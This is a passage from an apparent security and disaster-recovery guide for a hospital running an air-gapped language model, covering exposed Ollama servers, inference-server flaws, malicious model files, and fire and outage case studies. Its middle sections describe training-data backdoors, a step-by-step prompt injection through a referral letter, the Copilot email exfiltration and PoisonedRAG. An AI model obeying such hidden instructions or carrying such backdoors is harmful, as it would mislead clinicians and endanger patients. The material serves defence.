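Some owners discover that a network they thought was air-gapped is connected to others. In January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the plant's firewall. It shut down a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already off for other reasons. Sean McGurk, who ran a US government cybersecurity centre, told Congress in 2011 that his teams had assessed hundreds of private industrial sites and never found the control network fully separate from the office network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two. McGurk's figures are old, and some of the sites may not have claimed to be isolated, but the figures are consistent with the hundreds of unintended communications a year that RAND's expert reported from classified networks.

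In 2026, AI companies disclosed that test environments they had believed were isolated had live internet access.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make on-premises. A technician might connect a laptop to a server to install a driver while the laptop is also on the guest Wi-Fi, or a cable change might put a BMC port on the office network. Neither case involves an intruder for the hospital to look for, so it needs to test its isolation from inside.

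### Why the record undercounts hidden operations

Nearly every known case came through a drive, a trusted person, a discarded disk or an unnoticed connection, but the public record is a poor guide to how often states enter isolated networks by other means. Three of the 17 sets of malware covered by ESET are known only from Vault 7, a 2017 leak of CIA documents, and ESET never found a working copy of any of them. If these three would have stayed secret without the leak, there are probably others that remain secret.

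The NSA's USB plug with a hidden radio also became public only through a leak. In 2014 David Sanger of the New York Times told PBS that such transmitters solved a problem the agency had with isolated Iranian computers in particular. ESET's work on malware wouldn't reveal such a device, so its finding that attackers don't use radio applies only to the software it could study.

Isolation also hides attacks. ESET points out that its products don't send reports back to the company from isolated machines, which delays discovery. Of the three malware cases, only agent.btz was discovered inside an isolated network, because defenders noticed a machine trying to reach the outside. The hospital can watch for the same thing, since nothing on its AI servers has a good reason to contact an internet address. Administrators will first have to turn off the update checks in ordinary programs, or they will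 be investigating false alarms every day.

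## Scans and audits of self-hosted AI software

An administrator who turns off automatic update checks has to learn about software flaws some other way and carry in the fixes by hand. There is little public evidence of how well isolated sites do this. The closest substitute is data on self-hosted models running on internet-connected machines, since researchers can find those machines and see which software version they run.

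### Counting servers on the open internet

Nearly all the counts concern Ollama, a free program that downloads an open model and starts serving it with one command. It accepts requests on port 11434, a numbered network channel, and doesn't ask for a password. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), anyone who can reach the port can use the owner's GPUs, list the installed models and copy them, including fine-tuned ones.

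Researchers can look for these servers in an existing catalogue or probe addresses themselves. Cisco used a catalogue in 2025: Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. In *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues probed port 11434 on every IPv4 address once a day for a year. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives a one-day count across all ports. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a collaboration between Censys and the security company SentinelOne, pools 293 days of scans. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, a study for the security company Intruder, Marr searched public certificate records for web addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm".

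| Scan | Period | Ollama servers found | Servers that answered a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2025 | 1,139 | 214 (18.8%) |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | About 1,500 of the 10,600 (14%) |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 in total | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total, 16,059 on the last day | Not tested |
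| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Not reported |
| Marr | 2026 | Over 5,200 | 1,652 (about 31%) |

The two largest totals count every address seen over many months, so they are far higher than the number of servers online on any one day. More than a quarter of the addresses that Xu and colleagues recorded appeared on a single day. Censys halved its count of 21,100 hosts after concluding that many of those in one Amazon network were honeypots, which researchers set up to attract and study attackers. That network held over half of the hosts, and most of them ran 49 or more different services, while no host at the German provider Hetzner ran more than 26.

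None of the scans measures what share of Ollama servers lack a password. Ollama has no built-in password, so owners who want one put a separate program, a reverse proxy, in front of it, and scanners then usually can't recognise the server. The percentages in the table are the shares of servers that answered a question. Cisco's 18 percent is a share of all the servers it found, and four in five of those had no model running. Marr questioned only servers that listed a model, so the difference between Cisco's figure and his 31 percent is not by itself evidence of the worsening trend he infers.

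Only Xu and colleagues have a consistent series. Their daily count rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,821 in late April, fell to about 11,500 by July and recovered to 16,059 the following February. The count grew 53 percent over the year, far less than comparing separate studies suggests. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated Cisco's search in April 2026 and found over 25,000 servers instead of 1,139, partly because Shodan had become better at indexing them.

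Whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default depends on how it is installed. According to Xu and colleagues, the ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but the official version for Docker, a popular way of packaging software, accepts them from other machines. Many tutorials also tell users to open the ordinary installation to other machines. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the data security company Cyera, says Ollama is open by default, while SentinelLABS says it is not, and both can be right because of this difference.

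LeakIX blames Ollama's maintainers, who have rejected requests for a built-in password, and finished code for one, since October 2023. The maintainers reply that owners need different kinds of login and can add one with a proxy. LeakIX says "nobody does it", but its scan couldn't count the owners who did. Marr's figures are better evidence for a built-in password. He found more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface that makes users create an account unless the owner turns this off, and only 24, or 0.2 percent, lacked a login. LeakIX also cites MongoDB, a database that once shipped without a password. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and its developer later changed the default.

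### Behind the firewall

A scan from the internet can't detect servers behind a firewall, so it misses on-premises systems there, whether well or badly run. Xu and colleagues also missed servers on other ports, which Censys estimates are over a quarter of the total, and servers that use IPv6, the newer address system. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports a single Ollama server over IPv6, but that scan mainly covered routers and gateways, which are unlikely to run language models.

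A missing password also matters inside a building. If the hospital ran Ollama with the Docker settings, anyone who unplugged a terminal and plugged in a laptop could copy the fine-tuned weights and use the model. Ollama doesn't log requests by default, according to LeakIX, so the administrators might never find out. A proxy that requires a login and logs requests would solve both problems.

The hospital can scan its own network. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a free scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that recognises more than 75 AI programs and has over 1,400 rules for known flaws. They argue that ordinary scanners do badly on AI software, partly because AI projects number their versions irregularly. The inference engine llama.cpp, for example, has build numbers such as b7824, and a scanner designed for numbers like "2.3.1" may wrongly clear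 a flawed version or raise a false alarm. Tencent's scanner confirms some flaws by testing for them and infers others from the version number alone, so an administrator should check which method produced a finding before acting on it. Updates to the scanner's rules have to be carried across the air gap, so the rules are only as current as the last delivery.

The scans show that people patch slowly even when their servers are connected directly to the internet. For each of five Ollama fixes, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses running an older version. By February 2026, only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of these addresses had upgraded, while 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. Old versions became rarer after the two fixes released in 2025, mostly because new servers ran newer software.

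The real upgrade rate is probably higher, since an owner who upgrades by replacing a rented machine may get a new address. Some of the outdated servers may also be honeypots. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, the last release before a fix for a flaw that gave attackers control of the machine, and someone building a decoy would naturally choose it. Even so, a hospital can't assume anyone will install fixes unless it is someone's job.

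### Flaws in the software that runs the model

Inference servers are large, young programs, and most of their serious flaws fall into a few types:

| Software | Type of flaw | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Unsafe deserialisation | Access to an internal port | 10 October 2024 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Container escape | A malicious container on the server | Announced in July 2025 |
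| Triton | Server takeover | Access to the server's public interface | 4 August 2025 |
| vLLM | Server takeover | A way to submit an image or video | Early 2026 |
| Ollama | Memory leak | Access to Ollama's port | 25 February 2026 |

A container packages a program with everything it needs and keeps it apart from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU by running a small helper program with full privileges on the host as each container starts. Because of a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, a container could supply a setting that made the helper load code from the container. That code then ran outside the container with control of the whole server. Wiz, which found the flaw, describes a three-line attack in *NVIDIAScape*.

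The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 for the flaw. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, gives 1.17.8 as the first safe version of the toolkit. According to the flaw's official record at MITRE, CISA knew of no attacks as of 18 July 2025, but by mid-August the record linked to two write-ups by an outside researcher. The hospital doesn't run strangers' containers, so its main risk would be a malicious container in a download.

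In August 2025 Wiz described three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server that an attacker without credentials could combine to take over the server, along with its prompts and weights. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private block of memory, which Triton's internal processes use to communicate. Triton's public interface let users name a memory block for their own data but didn't check whether the block was private. An attacker could therefore use the leaked name to read and change Triton's internal messages.

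Python's built-in pickle tool turns stored or transmitted data back into a program's working objects, a process called deserialisation. Pickle can run code contained in the data, so a program should never use it on data from an untrusted source. In November 2025 Oligo Security described a set of flaws it named ShadowMQ. Meta's Llama Stack had used pickle to read messages arriving on a network port, and Oligo found nearly the same code in inference software from NVIDIA, the vLLM project and others, because developers had copied it from one another. Meta had removed pickle from its own version a year earlier. These ports connect the machines that share a model, so the hospital should make sure that only its two servers can reach them.

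The best-documented flaw of 2026 is CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama, which Cyera calls Bleeding Llama. An attacker uploads a model file that is labelled as containing more data than it does. When Ollama converts the file, it reads past the end into neighbouring memory, which may hold other users' prompts or passwords, and saves what it reads in a new model. The attacker then tells Ollama to send that model to a server they choose. An air gap would stop them from sending it to a server on the internet, but not to a laptop on the same network. Cyera estimates that 300,000 servers are exposed, which is more than Xu and colleagues or SentinelLABS counted over many months, and the advisory doesn't explain the estimate.

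Borecraft, a small technical site, points to another flaw reported in the same part of Ollama, CVE-2026-5757, and says it isn't clear whether the same fix covers both. The vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778, combined an error message that leaked a memory address with a fault in decoding images. It is more serious for an isolated site than its rarity suggests, because an outsider could send a hospital a crafted image and wait for someone to load it.

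### Code hidden in models and packages

Many older model files use the pickle format, so merely loading one can run whatever code its maker put there. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early 2024, and that others were still turning up a year later. A hospital can refuse pickle files, because Safetensors, a Hugging Face format that stores only numbers and their labels, is now common for language models. Smith and Ingram's statement that alternative formats are limited is therefore too pessimistic.

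Other formats have loopholes. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers put custom code in a model and now has a safe mode that blocks it. Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still loads the old, unprotected code if the file is labeled as coming from an older version. Some models also come with Python files that run if the user agrees to trust them. A file can carry a harmful instruction even without code, because many files include the template that wraps each user's question, and anyone who edits the template can add a sentence to every prompt.

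Quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, can also activate a hidden behaviour. Smith and Ingram cite research in which a language model behaved normally at full precision but maliciously once quantised. SentinelLABS found that 72 percent of the quantised models it saw used 4-bit formats, and strangers had probably converted many of them. The hospital stores its weights in 8 bits, so it has to test that exact version, because testing the publisher's full-size original wouldn't be enough.

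Attackers can also get in through Python packages. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public Python index. A test version of PyTorch needed a package with that name from PyTorch's own index, but Python's installer installed the public one instead. The malicious package collected usernames, settings and files from users' home directories and sent them out.

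In March 2026 attackers stole the publishing credentials of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many models, and released two malicious versions. They gained access through a security scanner that the project used when building its releases. The malicious code searched for passwords and cloud keys, and in one version it ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. PyPI took both versions down within hours.

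Neither package could have sent the data it collected out of an air-gapped network, but they could still have deleted records or damaged the model. LiteLLM's code could also have run on the internet-connected machine that downloads updates.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor can also come from training. In research published in October 2025 and cited by TrendAI, Anthropic worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to test how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

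With 100 such documents, the backdoor didn't work reliably. With 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

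The backdoor only made the models give one useless answer, and a subtler behaviour, such as recommending a particular drug, might need more documents. The researchers also saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which the hospital does itself. If the hospital trained its model on 50,000 clinical letters, 250 would be 0.5 percent of them, and a staff member could probably add that many without anyone noticing.

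Detection has improved a little since. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of these examples, then tries the fragments as triggers and looks for unusual internal activity. Users don't need to know the trigger in advance, but they do need the model's weights, which the hospital has. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the hospital's, and it works best on backdoors that always give the same output, so a clean result would be mildly reassuring at most.

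### Prompt injection without an internet connection

Viggh and Tsagaratos count prompt injection among the reasons for air-gapping a model, and isolation stops one common result of it, the leaking of data outside the network. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Copilot read the email while answering an unrelated question, followed the instructions hidden in it and put the data into the web address of an image, which then loaded automatically. On an isolated network, the image request would not have left the network.

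But many attackers don't need the data to leave. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review. The people who hid it wanted a different answer and would have got one from an air-gapped model as well. A patient who wanted a strong painkiller, or a supplier who wanted an order, could try the same with the hospital:

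1. Someone writes instructions in white text in a referral letter and sends it.
2. Staff load the letter into the record store, as they do with every other letter.
3. A doctor asks about the patient, and the search adds the letter to the prompt.
4. The model can't reliably tell the letter's contents from its own instructions, so it may leave out an allergy or recommend the painkiller.

In 2025, researchers in Germany reported 594 attacks on four leading models of the time, using instructions hidden in medical images. Every model was vulnerable. Some instructions were too faint for people to notice, yet they made models miss visible tumours. Newer models resist these attacks better, but a hospital that brings in a new model once a year is using an older one most of the time.

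False records in the database a model searches can change its answers even if they contain no hidden instructions. PoisonedRAG tested this by adding five false texts about a chosen question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the false answer about 90 percent of the time.

The damage also depends on what the model is allowed to do. SentinelLABS considers tool use, such as searching files or running commands, the most serious risk among exposed servers, and reports that 48 percent of hosts offered it. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists the ability for any model that supports it, whether or not a tool is connected. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw of this kind in LangChain, a framework for building AI applications. A component for solving sums ran whatever Python code the model wrote, so a hostile prompt could run commands on the server, even an air-gapped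 one.

A hidden instruction can mislead one doctor if the hospital's model can only read records. If the model can also write to them, it could copy the resulting false statement into other files, and a later export could carry confidential data out on an approved drive. The hospital can limit these risks without relying on the network by restricting each search to the patient in question, preventing the model from changing records, and showing the doctor the passages each answer is based on.

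### Carrying one update across the gap

Suppose a new version of the hospital's inference server fixes a serious flaw. Bringing it in safely takes several steps:

1. An administrator downloads it on a connected computer that has no other purpose, along with every package it depends on. A list of exact versions and sources prevents the kind of substitution that torchtriton relied on. Python's installer can run a package's code even while only downloading it, so the administrator wipes the computer afterwards.
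2. The administrator checks each file's signature and compares its hash with the publisher's. This catches a damaged or substituted file. It wouldn't have caught LiteLLM's malicious versions, which came from the project's real account.
3. Two malware scanners examine the files, and another tool looks for code in the model files. They find mainly what someone has already reported.
4. The hospital installs the update on a separate test machine with no patient data. Staff run the same fixed questions as in the weekly check and watch for attempts to connect elsewhere. A cheap machine with one GPU can test the software but not how it behaves across eight.
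5. Someone other than the administrator approves the update, after checking that the publisher hasn't withdrawn it in the meantime.
6. The administrator copies the files to a write-once disc, which can't bring anything back out, as the USB drives in known attacks on isolated networks did. A 100 GB Blu-ray disc can hold even the 70 GB model. Some sites use a data diode instead. A computer inside checks the hashes again.
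7. The hospital updates one of its two servers and keeps the old version ready. If answers get worse or the server crashes, staff switch back.

Each step takes time, and the flaw stays open throughout. These delays are illustrative, for a hospital that downloads updates once a month and approves them at a weekly meeting:

| Stage | Typical delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the monthly download | 15 days | 30 days |
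| Signature, hash and malware checks | 1 day | 1 day |
| Trial on the test machine | 7 days | 7 days |
| Waiting for approval | 4 days | 7 days |
| Transfer and installation | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 28 days | 46 days |

More than half of the typical delay is the wait for the monthly download. Downloading weekly would cut the total to about 17 days without weakening any checks. Even that is too slow for some software. Marr sampled one AI tool and found serious known flaws in over 90 percent of installations. A week later someone had found another serious flaw, and none of the installations had the fix for it. It may be best not to install such a tool.

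An emergency route, with a one-day trial and approval by phone, could bring in a fix within two or three days, but only if someone knows the fix is urgent. Borecraft reports that Ollama released its fix for Bleeding Llama on 25 February 2026 without marking it as a security release, and Cyera's advisory is dated 5 May, 69 days later. A hospital that took in only announced security fixes would have learned of the flaw at the same time as attackers. A hospital using the routine monthly route would typically have installed the fix by 25 March, and by 12 April at the latest.

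Delaying an update can also protect the hospital. If it had downloaded LiteLLM on the morning in March 2026 when a malicious version was available, the file's hash would have been valid, but the week-long trial would have given news of the compromise time to arrive before the file crossed the air gap. Waiting a week is therefore a reasonable default, and the hospital can shorten it when a flaw is serious and easy to reach. A flaw that requires a connection to the server is less urgent on an isolated network than on the internet, but one that a crafted image or document can trigger is nearly as urgent as anywhere else, since outsiders send the hospital files every day.

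Switching back to the old version reopens the flaw that the update closed. It may also fail if the new version has already changed the format of the record store, so staff should copy the store before they install the update and practise switching back on the test machine. Since the old version's signature stays valid, the administrator should remove that version from the list of approved software once the new one has run for a few weeks without trouble.

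## Outages and disasters: what was lost and what recovery needs

The copy of the record store that the hospital makes before an update would also help after a fire, as long as it is kept in a different room from the servers. Operators of far larger sites have got this wrong. A fire shut down a South Korean government data centre in 2025, another destroyed a building of the French cloud company OVHcloud in 2021, and drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026. These data centres ran mostly ordinary servers, but AI servers are also vulnerable to fire and flooding.

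### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computers for South Korea's ministries. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon centre were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room when one caught fire. Such batteries keep servers running in a power cut until the generators start. The official account is *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). A former manager told the committee that the centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, but put batteries beside the servers after 2012. A fire at another Korean data centre in 2022 alerted NIRS to the danger, and it was moving the batteries back to the basement when the 2025 fire started.

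In September 2026, state auditors reported on the cause of the fire. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), a chain of subcontractors had illegally passed the work to two firms that weren't registered for electrical work. Those firms didn't fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulate the cable ends. NIRS knew that outside workers were coming but didn't check who they were. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that five months earlier an official had refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone.

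The NIRS fire started at about 20:15, and staff cut the power to the burning room at 23:02. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that 96 systems burned and that NIRS shut down another 551 to protect them from heat. Thirteen days after the fire, the government settled on a corrected total of 709, the figure given in Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Korean press reports traced the error to the outage of the management system that held the full list.

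On 29 September the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 destroyed systems, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Full recovery took 95 days. The figure for 20 October comes from Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Information System Recovery Rate Surpasses Half*:

| Date | Systems working again |
|---|---|
| 2 October | 110 of the 647 then known (17%) |
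| 9 October | 27% of 709 |
| 20 October | 373 of 709 (53%) |
| 14 November | 693, all those that stayed in Daejeon |
| 30 December | All 709, including 16 that moved to another centre |

The NIRS manual set no target times for recovery, so staff started with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems that auditors counted, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four weeks.

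Above all, Daejeon lacked a second set of machines. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers elsewhere, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. Only 352 of the 647 had backups at a remote site. In March 2024 a government body asked NIRS for a standby copy of a top-priority system, and NIRS replied that it would build no standby copies until it had settled its policy.

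The permanent loss was G-Drive, which stored officials' working files. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that it held 858 TB for 125,000 users and had no backup. The interior ministry attributed the lack of a backup to the system's large capacity and slow speed. The personnel ministry had reportedly kept all its work there. Size is a weak justification, because a link running at 10 gigabits per second could copy 858 TB in eight days, and later backups would need only the changed files. Even if slow storage had stretched the first copy to two months, NIRS had years in which to make it.

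The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including the cost to the public. NIRS had estimated 59.7 billion.

### The OVHcloud fire in Strasbourg

*Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, describes a data centre fire on 10 March 2021. The fire alarm reached the guard at 00:35, he called the fire service at 00:42, and it arrived at 00:59. The fire still destroyed one building and four rooms of another, and firefighters needed until 10:02 to put it out. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable.

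In the OVHcloud SBG2 fire, the detectors worked, but nothing in the building put out the fire automatically, and cutting the electricity took too long. BEA-RI didn't establish why the fire began almost simultaneously in batteries and in one of the power units beside them. Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud* (2022) reports that sensors had detected water in that power room minutes earlier, which suggests a possible cause but doesn't prove it. The building's design made things worse. Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* describes wooden floors rated to hold back fire for one hour and openings for cooling air that also let smoke spread.

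OVH (2022) replied that no regulation had required automatic extinguishing, and disputed the bureau's claim that the site had only one fire hydrant nearby. It still promised extinguishing systems at every site, walls that resist fire for two hours, separate battery rooms where possible, and switches that cut the power zone by zone.

ITPro's *Investigation underway into cause of OVH data centre fire* reports that OVH told customers to start their own disaster recovery plans. Some had none, and some said they had believed OVH was backing up their data. In 2023 a commercial court in Lille ruled for a customer whose backups had been in the same building as the originals.

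### The strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, while Iran was firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places.

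AWS splits each region into zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are many kilometres apart so that one fire or flood shouldn't affect two of them. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Software built to survive the loss of only one zone failed, and AWS urged its customers to restore from copies in other parts of the world. Customers who had copied their data only between zones were protected against accidents, but they needed more distant copies to be protected in a war. Most of the public detail comes from AWS's own notices, so the extent of the damage is less certain than in the two fires.

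### How long, and how much

Planners set two limits for each system before an outage. The recovery time objective is how long the service may be down. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, measured in time. If a hospital copies its records every night but takes a copy off site only on Fridays, it loses almost a week of records in a fire on Friday morning, because the nightly copies burn too.

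NIRS told the press that it made offline copies at the end of each month. The fire broke out on 26 September, so any system that depended on those copies would have lost nearly four weeks of data.

After the fire, the National AI Strategy Committee published draft targets by importance:

| System | Longest outage | Most data lost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: national core, such as the residents' register | 1 hour | None | Two sites running at the same time |
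| A2: essential to the public, such as disease control | 3–12 hours | A few minutes | A standby site with at least 20% of the capacity ready |
| A3: important office systems | 1–5 days | A few minutes | A live copy of the data, without spare servers running |
| A4: everything else | None set | None set | Backups stored in another place |

Making outages shorter costs much more. For 2026, the government planned to spend 212 billion won on running 13 systems at two sites each and 94 billion won on live data copies for 121 others. That is about 16 billion won per system compared with 0.8 billion, though the 13 are probably larger systems.

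One member of the committee's task force objected to the targets, saying that an agency that has to buy new servers through government procurement can't meet the five-day limit. The national health insurer told the task force that it allows four weeks or more for systems that have only off-site backups. That is probably more realistic for a site that has backups but no machines to load them onto.

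For the hospital, the AI assistant is an A3 system at most. Doctors managed without it two years ago and can still read patient files in the main records system, so a five-day outage would be a nuisance. But if the assistant becomes the only way to search old letters, it belongs in a higher class, and somebody has to notice when that happens.

### What an AI site has to restore

A list of the parts is short, and some of them are easy to forget:

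| Part | If no copy survives |
|---|---|
| Public model weights | Download them again, if the publisher still offers that version |
| Fine-tuned weights | Train again, if the training letters and settings survive |
| Record store | Export it again from the main records system, if that wasn't in the same room |
| Search index | Compute it again from the records, with the same indexing model |
| Configuration: system prompt, access rules, network settings | Rebuild it from memory |
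| Encryption keys | Nothing can be done, and the encrypted copies are useless |
| Exact software versions | Download them, then repeat the checks for anything that crosses the air gap |
| Compatible accelerators | Buy them |

People can overlook that using a restored search index requires the model that computed its numerical summaries. A different model produces numbers that don't match, so a hospital that restores the index but loses the small model that made it can't search its records until it has recomputed all the summaries.

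The copying itself is simple arithmetic. The 70 GB of weights are 560 gigabits, which take 56 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The other rows use the same sum:

| Data | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 70 GB: the hospital's weights | 56 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 500 GB: a text record store with its index | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 200 TB: records with X-rays and scans | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
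| 858 TB: G-Drive | 8 days | 79 days |

These are minimum times. An LTO-9 tape drive, a common type for backups, reads about 400 MB a second, so restoring 200 TB from a single drive takes nearly six days, even on a fast network. Decrypting and checking the files takes additional time. Almost any equipment can restore the hospital's model weights within an hour, but to get its scans back within a day, the hospital has to buy faster storage now or settle for restoring this year's scans first and the rest later.

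Copying also comes late in recovery. At Daejeon, crews restored cooling in the undamaged rooms at 05:30 on 28 September and the network and security equipment at 11:25, then began work on the systems themselves at 20:00. Machines on the fire floor that had escaped the flames had to be cleaned of dust first, which took until 17 October for one group of storage units.

### Why spare hardware is the hard part

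Everything in the list except the accelerators can be stored on a few disks in a safe. An official at NIRS told the committee that buying new equipment and restoring backups by hand had taken much of the recovery time. The cabinet approved 130 billion won for computing equipment on 21 October, 25 days after the fire. A hospital is unlikely to get similar government funding.

The wait for AI hardware changes with the market. In 2023 buyers of NVIDIA's H100 commonly reported waits of eight to eleven months, and by early 2024 the figure had fallen to three or four. Memory then became scarce. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its whole output for 2026, and two months later Micron announced that it would leave the consumer memory business to supply data centres. An eight-GPU server can hold 2 TB of ordinary memory besides the memory inside its GPUs, so a shortage of either memory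 or GPUs can delay it. A customer who wants two servers also queues behind companies that order tens of thousands of GPUs. The hospital can plan only with a lead time that its own supplier has put in a contract, and it should ask again each year.

Insurance pays money, but it doesn't shorten the wait for replacement GPUs. A same-day repair contract covers a failed part but usually not a room destroyed by fire. Buying used servers in a hurry raises the same doubts as other resold hardware, and nobody has time to check them.

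Replacement hardware may not run the old software. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs need version 12.8 or later of CUDA, the company's programming layer, and the main AI libraries added support for them only in 2025. If a hospital restored its 2024 software unchanged onto new Blackwell servers, the software would not work. The hospital would have to bring newer versions across the air gap and test them during the emergency.

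The replacement hardware also needs a room with enough power and cooling. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, so two of them at full load give off as much heat as seven electric kettles running continuously. The Blackwell successor draws up to 14.3 kW, and NVIDIA's largest systems need liquid cooling. An ordinary office has neither the wiring nor the air conditioning for this. The hospital should choose a backup server room in advance and have an electrician check it.

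### Getting by in the meantime

| Option | Time until it works | What it needs beforehand | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two servers in another building | Minutes to hours | Power, cooling, locks and a copy of the data | Half the capacity, and two rooms to guard |
| Smaller model on a spare workstation | Hours | A tested model and a copy of the records | Weaker answers |
| Working without AI | Immediate | Staff who remember how | Slower |
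| Emergency cloud service | Hours if prepared, weeks if not | A contract, legal approval and data already uploaded | May be forbidden |

Each of the hospital's servers can run the whole model, so the cheapest second site is another building on the grounds with one of the servers moved into it. A fire in one building would then destroy half the capacity, but the hospital could keep running the model without waiting for new hardware. A nearby site allows faster recovery but may be hit by the same disaster. A Korean ministry told the task force that recovery time approaches zero when the second site is within 50 km, because data can travel between the two almost instantly, but the Gulf strikes hit separate sites within one region. For a regional hospital, a second building a few hundred metres away protects against fire and burst pipes, and an encrypted copy of the data in another town protects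 against floods.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 GB and runs on a good gaming card. The hospital's single-GPU machine for testing updates could run it, if that machine isn't in the server room. Staff should test the smaller model with the weekly questions long before they need it, because a fallback that gets drug doses wrong is worse than no fallback.

Working without AI is the option most likely to succeed, but people practise it least. Some managers may resist a drill that stops a service. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs the country's reactors, told the committee that it tests its recovery by cutting power to its headquarters without warning, and that this depends on the determination of the company's head. The government planned to require every public body with a recovery site to hold a realistic drill at least once a year from April 2026.

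An organisation that keeps its data off the cloud can't simply rent GPUs for a month. Under the Korean plan, classified data must stay in government-controlled centres, while sensitive and public data may go to private clouds. Older systems could stay on-premises for now, with only their standby copy in a private cloud. A hospital could do something similar if its lawyers agree, but US law requires a signed agreement with any cloud company that handles patient data, and the GDPR also requires a contract. These should be in place before a disaster. Giving doctors a general cloud model for questions that contain no patient details would cost less.

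### How often accelerators fail

Hardware failures are much more common than fires. Guo and Tomlinson write that they occur "daily, sometimes hourly" in the largest AI data centres, and that one failed machine can stop a training run of several weeks, but they give no rates. The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and errors in the GPUs' memory caused another 72.

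That is about one interruption per 50,000 hours of GPU use. At the same rate, a site with 50,000 GPUs would have one every hour, which agrees with Guo and Tomlinson, and the hospital, with sixteen GPUs, would have one about every four months. These estimates are rough because many of Meta's interruptions were software or network problems, and an interruption often ends with a restart rather than a replacement.

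Recent data suggest that newer GPUs are less reliable than older ones in some parts and more reliable in others. In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois published an analysis of 11.7 million GPU-hours on a university supercomputer with 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs. The H100s had memory errors about three times as often per GPU as the older A100s, but their other critical components were much more reliable. The researchers projected that a large system needs about 5 percent more machines than its work requires, to cover failures. The hospital has only sixteen GPUs, so a 5 percent margin would be less than one GPU, which it can't buy. A technician will also usually take the whole server out of service to replace a single GPU. The hospital therefore has to be able to manage on one server for a few days at a time, several times over the machines' lives.

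### How often to save a training run

A server that answers questions loses little when it crashes, since it can reload the weights and resume. A crash can erase days of work from a training run, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a crash but take more time to write.

Suppose each save stops training for a time *w*, the machine fails on average once every *M*, and the software saves every *T*. Writing takes up a share *w/T* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and so destroys *T/2* of work, which happens once every *M*:

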